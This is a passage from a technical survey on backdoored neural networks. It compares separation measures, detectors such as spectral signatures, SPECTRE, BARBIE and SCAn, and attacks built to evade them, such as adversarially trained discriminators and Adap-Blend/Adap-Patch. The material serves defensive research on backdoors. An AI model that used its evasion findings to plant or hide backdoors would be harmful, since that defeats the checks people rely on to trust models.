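Measures can disagree just as sharply in trained networks. *INSEP* (2026) describes a language model trained to make its refusals harder to remove. The distance between the means of two groups of prompts fell about a hundredfold, and the direction that attackers normally estimate separated held-out prompts no better than chance, but the whitened direction Σ⁻¹Δ separated them perfectly. This case involves refusals rather than a backdoor, but the same measures apply to both.

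Mahalanobis distance is zero when the means coincide, even if the groups have different shapes. Two other distances compare whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one group into the other. The kernel mean distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarities within and between groups. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) gives the usual formula:

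MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ come from one group, y and y′ come from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). The scale σ is usually the median distance between points.

The next table, also calculated for this report, compares the original example with one where every poisoned sample sits at the centre of the clean cloud. The calculation assumes that 3% of samples are poisoned, weights clean and poisoned samples equally in the boundary error, and uses σ² = 128.

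| Measure | Round groups 6 apart | Poisoned samples at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| Error of the best linear boundary | 0.13% | 25% |
| Mahalanobis distance between means | 6 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 6 | 8 |
| MMD² | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In the second example, a sphere around the centre would separate the groups almost perfectly, because the poisoned samples lie near the centre and the clean points, which form a round 64-dimensional cloud, lie about 8 from it. But the silhouette score is negative, because clean points are closer to the poisoned samples than to each other. If half the samples were poisoned, the score would rise to 0.35, because it averages over all points and the poisoned ones score close to 1.

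Wasserstein distance has a different problem, because it can come out too large when computed from samples. Even among 5,000 points from the same round cloud in 64 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 8 away. Two samples from the same distribution can therefore appear further apart than the true distance of 6 in the first example. Averaging the distance over random one-dimensional projections reduces this error, but also shrinks the true gap from 6 to about 0.6.

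Comparing samples of the same kind shows how much of a measured distance is due to sampling. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) compares clean with poisoned activations in language models. It also compares two halves of the clean data, two halves of the poisoned data, and two mixed samples. If clean and poisoned activations differ, the distance between them should exceed the distances in these other comparisons.

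A difference in distribution between clean and poisoned samples may not help a defender identify the poisoned ones. In tests on image-text data, *TraceGuard* (2026) found a large Wasserstein distance between the two groups in one feature for two attacks, but the poisoned samples had shifted in the opposite direction from the one the detector treated as suspicious.

### Separation by chance

Training a classifier to distinguish the two groups avoids choosing a distance in advance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the procedure:

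1. Label every point by its group, using equal numbers from both.
2. Shuffle the points and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If both groups have the same distribution, test accuracy should be close to 50%. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) shows that for two Gaussians with the same known covariance, a linear version of this test detects a difference in means at the best possible rate, up to constant factors. A linear classifier can still miss groups that differ only in shape, as in the second example.

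The test set is essential because a linear classifier can separate its training points even when the groups don't differ. In a calculation made for this report, 5,020 points come from one round Gaussian in 512 dimensions, and 20 of them are labeled "poisoned" at random. Some direction gives all 20 a value of exactly 1, because there are far more dimensions than points to fit. The other 5,000 points average 0 in that direction, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. A value of 1 is therefore nearly five standard deviations out, and each of these points has about a one in three million chance of reaching it.

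A boundary just below 1 therefore almost certainly separates the two groups without error. But new "poisoned" points would also average 0 in that direction, so the boundary would miss nearly all of them. The sample means would also be about 5 apart, even though both groups come from the same distribution, but the silhouette score would correctly be close to zero.

This may slightly affect one of Qi and colleagues' results. Two attacks they designed to reduce separation had silhouette scores of 0.09 and 0.11. A linear support-vector machine still found a difference between poisoned and clean samples, though much smaller than for ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues appear to have plotted the same points they used to fit the boundary. With 150 poisoned samples and 64 features, chance alone would put the poisoned and clean means about 0.7 standard deviations apart, even if both sets came from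 the same spherical distribution.

Unequal groups also make plain accuracy misleading. With 150 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones, a classifier that calls everything clean is 97% accurate. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) instead averages the error rates of the two groups, which would give this classifier an error of 50%.

A classifier can distinguish two groups with better-than-chance accuracy even when they are barely separated. For groups of equal size, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the variance of accuracy under random guessing as 1/(4n), where n is the number of test points. With 10,000 test points, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence that the groups differ, even though they overlap almost completely.

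### What a defender can compute

A defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so they can compute a silhouette score only for clusters found without those labels, and these clusters may be unrelated to the poisoning. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, which compares the fit of one cluster with that of two, but it was largely unsuccessful.

Chen and colleagues' preprocessing may explain some of their low silhouette scores. Independent component analysis normally rescales its components to equal variance, including the variance that the poison adds. If 15% of a class is poisoned, this limits the gap between the clean and poisoned means to 2.8 standard deviations. Even if the two groups had no spread along that gap and equal variance in the other nine dimensions, the silhouette score would be only about 0.17, by this report's own calculation. Chen and colleagues measured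 0.10 to 0.33 for classes with this share of poison, so the assumptions are not exact, but scores in this range do not imply that the groups overlap much.

Spectral methods and likelihood-ratio tests can both miss a small group of poisoned images. *Checkerboard* reports a clean-label attack that poisoned 20 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class and succeeded about 96% of the time. Spectral signatures flagged none of the poisoned images and 15% of the clean ones. SCAn, a likelihood-ratio test, gave the target class a score of 0.48, far below its detection threshold of 7.39. The paper attributes both failures to overlap between poisoned and clean representations.

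SCAn would probably fail here even without overlap, because it tends to choose the wrong split when the poisoned group is small. At a share of 0.4%, the two groups' means would have to be over 12.7 standard deviations apart for it to choose the right one. The paper's plots show heavy overlap with a slight local shift, but two-dimensional plots can hide a gap. For example, Bergam and colleagues construct a dataset of two clear clusters plus one badly placed point, and t-SNE draws the whole dataset as a single blob.

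### BARBIE: measuring influence on the label

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) rejected clustering and plain distances because an attacker can train a network to bring poisoned and clean representations closer together. They also wanted to check a finished model without any clean or poisoned images. Because triggered inputs must still change the label for an attack to work, they measured how strongly one representation controls the output when mixed with another.

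Split the network at a middle layer, and let f_c be everything after it. For a representation v_b that the network assigns to class b and another, v_k, that it assigns to class k, the relative competition score is

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f_c((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) gives class k.

For example, suppose f_c is a single linear layer whose output for b is 6 higher than its output for k on v_b, and 4 lower on v_k. In the mixture, b leads k by 6(1 − β) − 4β, which reaches zero at β = 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If a trigger raised b's lead on v_b to 16, the score would be 0.8.

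Zhang and colleagues first tried this with real images on five VGG-16 networks. The target class of an ordinary patch backdoor had an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 for two highlighted classes in a benign network. Other backdoors produced unusually low scores. The target class averaged 0.17 when the trigger varied by image and 0.35 for an attack designed to reduce separation. The source class of a source-specific backdoor averaged 0.32. A detector must therefore look for both unusually high and unusually low scores.

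BARBIE works without images by using optimisation to find representations that strongly produce each label. It finds one set by maximising the label's score, and another by also suppressing the other labels, which should bring out the trigger's contribution. It then computes scores for all pairs of classes and summarises them with averages, differences and measures of the distribution's shape. BARBIE takes the range of these values seen in known benign models, widens it to reduce false alarms, and flags any model whose values fall outside it.

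On four datasets, BARBIE detected 84% to 100% of backdoored models for every attack in the main tests, and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of benign models. Without the widened range, it wrongly flagged 16% to 22%. Detection was weaker for DRUPE, at 74% and 86% in two tests. DRUPE attacks self-supervised encoders and reduces the Wasserstein distance between clean and poisoned representations.

Later tests of BARBIE were much less favourable. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models while evaluating a competing method. BARBIE detected 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones, so a positive result was only weak evidence of a backdoor. Yu and colleagues suspect that clean models trained from different random starting points vary too much to fit within BARBIE's normal range. *Checkerboard*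 reports that BARBIE detected 2% of models with the paper's own clean-label backdoor and flagged 7.3% of clean models.

Even when BARBIE works, an abnormal score shows that a model responds unusually to mixtures, but doesn't show that triggered and clean inputs form separate groups in latent space. If f_c is linear, two representations that differ only in directions that don't affect the class scores get the same competition score, however far apart they are. This is less of a problem at the middle layer, because later layers may respond to more of those directions.

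### What a report of separation should include

A report of separation should name the layer where it was measured, because the choice of layer affects the results. Zhang and colleagues usually got the best results from a middle layer, but Chen and colleagues detected poison on MNIST better when they used only the last hidden layer.

A paper that reports separation should define the groups it compares. Comparing poisoned samples with clean images of the target class tests latent separation, but if the clean group contains other classes, the result also reflects ordinary differences between classes. The paper should also state whether the images are from the training set or new, since a network may represent new triggered images differently from those it was trained on.

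Papers should report the number of poisoned samples along with their share of the target class and of the whole training set. For the Blended attack, SPECTRE removed 84% of the poisoned samples when there were 50 and 97% when there were 100. Some scores also depend on the proportions because of how they are defined. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) scores single features in language models, and counts a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest. If half the samples contain the trigger, even a feature that perfectly detects it can count as active on only a tenth of the triggered samples.

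A study that measures separation with a classifier should report the error for each group on held-out points. These errors are imprecise when a group is small. If there are 20 poisoned samples and half are held out, random guessing would often put the average of the two groups' errors anywhere from 35% to 65%. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows the range of errors that chance can produce.

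Finally, researchers should run the same images through a comparable network trained without the poison. Planes labelled "bird" will probably be separate from birds in that network too, so only the additional separation is due to the backdoor. For example, in *INSEP*, the whitened direction that separated the prompts perfectly in the trained model also separated them in the first layer of an untrained one. Testing more than one architecture is also useful. In t-SNE plots by Yu and colleagues, the Blended attack produced separate groups in a ResNet-18 but not in a GoogLeNet.

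## 2019 to 2026: Whether a working backdoor needs separation

A network could have a working backdoor even if it gave triggered inputs the same representations as clean inputs of the target class, because the final layer computes the label from the representation alone. A perfect measure of separation would not detect such a backdoor.

Let R be the region of the last hidden layer where the target class has the highest score. Let D be the distribution of clean target-class representations and W the distribution of triggered representations. The attack success rate is W(R), the probability that a triggered representation falls in R, and the accuracy on clean target-class images is D(R). If W = D, these two rates are equal. For example, if the target class is "bird" and the network classifies 92% of clean bird images correctly, it would also classify 92% of triggered images as birds.

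The match doesn't have to be exact. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that W and D give to any one region. Since R is one such region,

|W(R) − D(R)| ≤ TV.

With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, the best possible detector is wrong on a fraction (1 − TV)/2 of them, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If TV is 0.1, the best detector is wrong 45% of the time, and the attack success rate is within ten percentage points of the accuracy on the target class.

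This shows that such a network is possible, not that training would produce one. It also concerns only one layer. A triggered truck and a clean deer are different images, so at least one earlier layer must represent them differently. A match also doesn't require the network to erase the original content. For example, the network could represent triggered trucks like deer on grass and triggered ships like deer in snow. The triggered images as a whole would match the target class, but their representations would still distinguish trucks from ships.

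### Attackers who control training

An attacker who controls training can train the network to represent triggered and clean inputs similarly. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell triggered representations from clean ones. At the same time, they trained the classifier to give the labels they wanted and to make the discriminator fail.

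The trigger was a white square on 5% of the whole training set. The table shows how two detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, performed on the resulting networks. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters from activation clustering match the true clean and poisoned groups, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The last two columns are for spectral signatures. The clean share in the last column is calculated from the published counts and the stated number of deletions.

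| Network and data | Rand index, ordinary backdoor | Rand index, with discriminator | Poisoned samples deleted, with discriminator | Clean target-class images deleted, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 37% | about 51% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 53% | about 43% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 32% | nearly all |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 46% | about 89% |

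After a defender filtered the data with spectral signatures and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded 90% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for ordinary backdoors. After activation clustering, it succeeded 74% to 96% of the time, even though Tan and Shokri assumed the defender would pick the better cluster to delete.

The VGG network on CIFAR-10 comes closest to the ideal. Its clusters matched the true groups no better than chance, and the spectral signatures method deleted poisoned and clean images at similar rates. The traffic-sign networks behaved differently. The method deletes the images farthest from the class mean along one direction, and in the DenseNet network these included nearly all the clean images, so the images closest to the mean were almost all poisoned. The two groups still differed greatly along that direction, but the method deleted images from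 the wrong end of the ranking.

The discriminator's task may explain why matching was incomplete. As Tan and Shokri write the objective, the discriminator compares triggered inputs with clean inputs from all classes, not only the target class. If the backdoor works, these two groups cannot have the same distribution in the last hidden layer. For example, if an attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds 97% of the time, 97% of triggered inputs fall in the region classified as the target class, compared with about 10% of clean inputs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.87, however long training continues.

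*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a 2021 attack by Doan and colleagues with a similar objective. The attack trains a trigger generator to change the label while reducing a version of the Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean representations. The comparison again covers clean inputs in general. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) argues that bringing the representations together does not necessarily make a backdoor harder to detect, because the triggered inputs may also become less typical of ordinary data.

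Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, chose the target class as the comparison but matched only its mean. Their penalty is the squared distance between each triggered representation h and the mean μ_D of clean target-class representations. If triggered representations have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W, the average penalty is

E‖h − μ_D‖² = ‖μ_W − μ_D‖² + Tr(Σ_W),

where Tr(Σ_W) is their total variance. The first term closes the gap between the means. The second rewards the network for squeezing triggered inputs into a single point, whereas clean images remain spread out. At its minimum, the penalty would therefore replace a difference in means with a difference in variance, as in the earlier example where every poisoned sample sat at the centre of the clean cloud.

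The attack worked 99.9% of the time on traffic signs, and the model's clean accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.1% for ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues describe the representations of clean and triggered inputs as inseparable. The penalty alone cannot guarantee that, because a method such as Beatrix can in principle still detect the difference in covariance.

### Triggered images that keep their true labels

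In a poison-only attack, the attacker supplies some of the training data and the victim trains the network normally, so training does not penalize separation. Qi and colleagues asked whether poisoned data alone could suppress it. They began with two informal explanations of why separation arises.

One explanation for the separation is that the trigger's signal is too strong. To classify a triggered image of a truck as a deer, the network learns a signal large enough to outweigh any content, and this signal separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. This is similar to the amplification that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018.

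The other possibility is that the network learns a shortcut, a separate rule that assigns the target label from the trigger and ignores the input's content. The network would then be solving two nearly unrelated tasks, and training would do little to make it represent their inputs alike.

Both explanations suggest the same countermeasure, keeping the true labels on some triggered training images so that the trigger alone no longer decides the label. TaCT, the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues, does this with its cover images.

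Nguyen and Tran (2021) had used a related idea in *WaNet*, an attack in which the attacker controls training. They used a particular image warp as the trigger and trained the network to give images with other warps their true labels. Without this step, the network tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. On CIFAR-10, the trained network assigned 99.6% of triggered images to the target class and correctly classified 93.6% of images with other warps.

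Qi and colleagues built two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, on the blended-picture and patch triggers. Both also vary the trigger between training and test images. The table compares them with the six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 150 poisoned samples each (0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class).

| Measure | Six earlier attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
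| Attack success rate | 89.0% to 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Silhouette score of the true groups | 0.26 to 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Poisoned samples removed by spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poisoned samples removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8% to 7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poisoned samples in either new attack. Clean accuracy was 91.6% under one attack and 91.5% under the other, compared with 92.0% without poisoning.

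When both the triggers and the labels change, it is hard to tell which change mattered. Three comparisons help because each uses the same family of triggers with and without the correctly labelled images.

| Trigger | Attack success, without → with correctly labelled images | Removed by SPECTRE, without → with correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Several patches | 100% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 0% |
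| Blended picture, varied | 89.0% → 76.5% | 67.3% → 6.9% |
| Separate pixels | 87.7% → 73.8% | 64.0% → 10.0% |

The correctly labelled images account for most of the drop in detection, and for the patches they barely weaken the attack. Varying the trigger also reduces detection somewhat, since SPECTRE removes 96.4% of the samples in the ordinary blended attack.

### How much separation remains

SPECTRE's 0% removal rate probably overstates how well poisoned and clean samples mix. In these tests, SPECTRE chose the class with the highest outlier score and deleted 225 images from it. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would remove about 4% of the poisoned samples, or roughly 20 of the 450 across three runs. SPECTRE removed none, which suggests that it chose the wrong class.

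In three ordinary attacks on traffic-sign data, SPECTRE also removed none of the poisoned samples, although spectral signatures removed 71% to 98% of them. SPECTRE's failure to remove any poisoned samples is therefore weak evidence about how far apart the poisoned and clean samples are.

Spectral signatures, which deletes images from every class, removed 13.3% and 10.0% of the poisoned samples in the two new attacks. This is a poor result for a defender, but two to three times better than random deletion. The removal rate also varied by network. In a VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's while deleting about 4% of clean images, but in a MobileNet-V2 it removed only about 3% of the poisoned samples.

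Qi and colleagues leave open whether a poison-only attack can also remove the small difference that remained under their linear boundary.

Stronger suppression also weakens the attack. The next table shows Adap-Blend with 150 poisoned samples and a growing number of triggered images that keep their labels.

| Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining |
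|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Beyond about 200, further suppression gains the attacker nothing against SPECTRE and makes the backdoor less reliable.

The number of poisoned samples affects both how often the attacks succeed and how easily they are detected. With 50 poisoned samples, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time and Adap-Patch 75.1%. With 1,000, or 2% of the training set, both became much easier to detect, even though Qi and colleagues increased the correctly labelled images in proportion. They suggest that the trigger becomes so common that the network learns a strong signal for it anyway.

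*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent result at a still higher poisoning rate, using Adap-Blend to poison 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. SCAn, which had removed none of the poisoned samples at a rate of 0.3%, found 99.2% of them and wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean images.

### What the result says about encoding

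The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Keeping some true labels penalises a strong trigger signal and also rules out a shortcut that ignores content, so separation should fall under either explanation.

Source-specific backdoors such as TaCT show that neither explanation is complete. TaCT too requires the network to use the image's content. When Qi and colleagues ran it with Adap-Patch's triggers and twice as many correctly labelled images as poisoned ones, SPECTRE still removed 99.3% of the poisoned samples.

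In TaCT, the class of a triggered image determines whether it keeps its label. The network can learn either a strong signal that works only against the source class or a shortcut that requires both the trigger and source-class content. In Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, chance determines which triggered images keep their labels, so no general rule about content predicts which ones do.

A network could then learn the poisoned samples partly one at a time, from incidental details of each picture. This might scatter them through the target class instead of gathering them in a cluster. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images whose loss falls early, found 82.1% of poisoned samples in the ordinary blended attack but only 0.1% in Adap-Blend. They attribute the difference to the extra training that a network needs to learn such a trigger. This slower learning is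 consistent with the network memorising individual images but does not establish it, because a weaker trigger signal would also slow learning.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) offers some support for the strong-signal explanation. It measures how far poisoned samples lie from the centre of the clean target class, and finds that poisoned samples are harder to detect when the attacker chooses images near the boundary between classes. Such images contain less evidence for their true class, so a weaker trigger signal is enough. But they also start closer to the target class, so they would end up closer to it even if the trigger moved every image the same distance.

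A more direct test would compare the trigger's displacement in networks trained with and without the correctly labelled images. If an overly strong signal causes separation, adding these images should shrink the displacement, especially in directions that raise the target's score. If a shortcut causes it, the displacement might stay as large but depend more on the image's content.

The results also don't show that a working backdoor needs no separation, because the silhouette scores and detection rates describe poisoned training samples, while the attack success rate describes test images with a different version of the trigger. A network could mix the poisoned training samples with clean images and still place the triggered test images far from the clean ones.

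One defence suggests that the trigger does dominate at test time. STRIP overlays an image with other images and flags it if the network's prediction stays confident, a sign that the trigger outweighs the content. For Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP caught 21.3% of the poisoned training samples but 99.9% of the triggered test images, with about 10% false alarms in both cases. With three less effective test triggers, the detection rate fell along with the attack success rate:

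| Attack success rate | Triggered test images caught by STRIP |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

So for Adap-Patch, the test images that make the attack succeed seem to carry a strong signal that the training samples lack. STRIP works from predictions, so its results do not prove that those images are separate in the last hidden layer. Adap-Blend does not show the same pattern. STRIP caught only 7.4% of its test images, fewer than the 14.3% it caught for the ordinary blended attack.

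### Detection after 2022

Some later tests found these attacks much easier to detect with the original methods. In *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures found 86% of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples and 84% of Adap-Blend's, and activation clustering found 92% and 88%. False-alarm rates were 7% to 9%. These results differ so much from those of Qi and colleagues that how well the attacks suppress separation must depend heavily on the training set-up or the amount of poison.

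Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared nine detectors in November 2026. Their own method needs a small set of clean images, 30 per class in the main tests. It approximates each training image's representation h_i with a weighted average of clean representations from the same class, choosing the weights separately for each image, and keeps the remainder:

r_i = h_i − Σ_j α_ij h_j, with α_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j α_ij = 1.

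The average should account for ordinary variation, such as a deer's pose. The method then looks for a shift that many remainders in one class share. It selects the classes where this shift is unusually large and scores each image in them by its remainder along the shift.

The table shows results for Adap-Blend. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples found, then the share of all clean images wrongly flagged.

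| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of whole training set | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Approximate poisoned share of target class | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 13.6% / 3.8% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| Beatrix after sharpness-aware training | 64.0% / 5.0% | 78.6% / 5.1% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
| SPECTRE, told the target class and number of poisoned samples | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
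| Activation gradients | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| Method of Yang, Huang and colleagues | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

The second row limits what we can conclude from these results about the original attack. Qi and colleagues poisoned about 3% of the target class, and even the CIFAR-10 test here used three times that share. The overall poisoning rate on Tiny ImageNet looks similar to theirs, but each of its 200 classes has only 500 images, so the 300 poisoned samples make up more than a third of the target class.

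SPECTRE does far better on CIFAR-10 when it is given the target class. It deleted about 500 images, roughly 417 of them poisoned, while random deletion would have caught about 45. On CIFAR-100, where there were as many poisoned images as clean ones, it did worse than random deletion, which would have removed half of the poisoned images. The published rates imply that SPECTRE deleted about 83% of the clean images, so it largely separated the two groups but treated the clean images as the outliers.

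The false-alarm rates in the last row are shares of all clean images, so the rate within the target class could be much higher. On CIFAR-10, 3.6% is about 1,770 images, which would be about a third of the target class's clean images if they were all in that class. The same calculation gives about 60% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If the scores of clean and triggered images followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to a gap of only 2 to 2.6 standard deviations, and the best threshold would misclassify 10% to 16% of images. Much of the method's success therefore comes from finding the right class. When Yang, Huang and colleagues removed the step that selects suspicious classes, false-alarm rates across all attacks rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

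The method also used features from the last block of a ResNet-18, before pooling, so its success does not show that the groups are separate in the last hidden layer.

The rows for Beatrix suggest that a defender can increase separation by changing how the network trains. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) proposes training the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, in order to widen the gap between poisoned and clean samples. When the network was trained this way, Beatrix found more of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples on all three datasets, with similar or slightly higher false-alarm rates.

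### Looking beyond the representation

Influence-based detection looks at what each example teaches the network. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) explains the idea. Poisoned samples share a trigger, so removing one should affect the prediction for another more than removing a clean example affects the prediction for another clean one. The standard estimate of the influence of training example a on example b is

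−∇ℓ(b)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(a),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that giving a more weight would lower the loss on b.

*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied existing detectors and simple statistics to measures of influence on the network's parameters. Across eight attacks, the silhouette score was on average 122% higher than for ordinary representations. Over three datasets, the average attack success rate after defence fell from 47.2% to 3.8%. These averages do not show how well the method handles the attacks that suppress separation most. A large percentage increase can also start from a very low score, as in a rise from 0.09 to 0.20, for example, which is about 122%.

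The final layer's gradient cannot add information about which samples are poisoned beyond what the label and the last hidden layer's representation, h, already provide. The weight gradient for one example is (p − e)hᵀ, where p is the list of class probabilities and e has a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. Since p depends only on h, two examples with the same label and the same h have the same final-layer gradient. Influence can amplify small differences in h, but if two groups match exactly in the last hidden layer, any separation must come from the weights of earlier layers.

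Yuan and colleagues' method also depends on earlier layers. For each image, it computes how the score of the image's label would change with the activations at a given layer, then compares the directions of these gradients. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the label's row of final-layer weights, so it is the same for every image with that label. In earlier layers, it depends on which features are active. The target class usually stood out most in the later convolutional layers, before the end of the network.

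At a poisoning rate of 10% of the whole training set, this method found 89.3% of Adap-Blend's samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of them on Tiny ImageNet, with false alarm rates of 0.3% and 0.2%. SCAn did better on CIFAR-10 using representations alone, so results at this high rate are a weak test of suppressed separation. The comparison by Yang, Huang and colleagues includes a more informative result at 1%, where the method found 97.0% of the samples on CIFAR-10 and flagged only about 84 clean images. The 2023 preprint of the activation-gradient paper also reports higher silhouette scores for gradients than for activations across eight attacks.

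Other detectors follow an image through several layers. *TED++* (2025) describes poisoned samples that separate from clean ones in the middle layers of a ResNet-18 and rejoin them later. The evidence is UMAP plots, which can distort distances much as t-SNE does, but this path is what one would expect if a network had to recognise a trigger before giving the image a representation typical of the target class. *TED++* also names both of Qi and colleagues' attacks as difficult cases for an earlier method based on nearest neighbours. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that a layer-by-layer method works against both attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

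A defender may also be able to recognise a backdoored model without finding the poisoned samples. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tested 88 models with backdoors from either Adap-Patch or LOTUS, an attack that uses different triggers for different groups of images. Its method identified 87 of them and their target classes, and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean models.

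## 2018 to 2023: Telling a poisoned cluster from a natural subgroup

A cluster separate from the rest of its class may contain poisoned samples or just unusual clean images, such as the birthday cake pictures that Huang, Erfani and colleagues found in a public dataset. Both 2018 detection papers report tests of whether natural variety within a class interferes with their methods.

### Deliberately mixed classes

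Tran and colleagues merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one class, "pets". In eight runs they put triggers on cars and labelled them as pets, and in eight more they put triggers on pets and labelled them as cars. Their spectral-signature method removed every poisoned sample from the pets class. In the more uniform car class, it missed between one and six poisoned samples in four of the eight runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% in all 16 runs.

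The covariance formula roughly limits how far apart the cat and dog representations could have been. If a class consists of two equal halves whose means are a distance d apart, the split adds 0.25d² to the variance along the line between the means. If 5% of the class is poisoned and the poisoned mean is a distance D from the clean mean, the poison adds 0.0475D² along the line between those two means. The natural split would therefore add more variance than the poison if d were more than about 44% of D. Since the method found all the poison, the distance between cats and dogs was probably below that threshold.

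Chen and colleagues tested whether 2-means would split a varied class into its natural subgroups instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. Their varied classes were the merged digits 7, 8 and 9, and a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. In all five experiments with mixed target classes or mixed sources, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with at least 99.9% accuracy.

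Poison was present in all of these experiments. There is less evidence about false alarms, which depend on what happens in a mixed class without poison. The 30/70 split of the clean 7s, 8s and 9s is about what one would expect if one digit had separated from the other two, although the clean 4s split the same way. The reclassification test correctly identified the merged class as clean, but it works only if the new network can learn to recognise the removed images from the rest of the class. If a few images look unlike anything else in their class, a network trained without them may not give them that class's label, and the test could wrongly flag them as poisoned.

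### Why subgroups stay together, and when they separate

Chen and colleagues suggest that a network has to learn to tell two digits apart only when they have different labels, as a 6 and a 7 do here but a 7 and an 8 do not. In their plot, the poisoned samples are much more separate from the 7s, 8s and 9s than those digits are from one another.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where each image has some features common to its whole class and others specific to its subgroup. During training, the neurons that detect common features strengthen faster than those that detect subgroup features, by a factor that grows with the number of subgroups. By the end of training, the network can hardly detect the subgroup features.

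Real networks often keep more detail than this. When Yang and colleagues merged classes, for example, the original classes stayed apart. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found that subgroups under one label separate better when they are very different than when they follow a natural hierarchy. The linear separability of the representations did not always match how well clustering recovered the subgroups, so clustering may miss a subgroup that the network represents.

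The mixed classes used in 2018 were therefore fairly easy cases, because the merged groups were similar, such as cats and dogs, and about equally large. A small group of very dissimilar images would be harder to tell from poison, since poisoned images usually form a small, dissimilar group too.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

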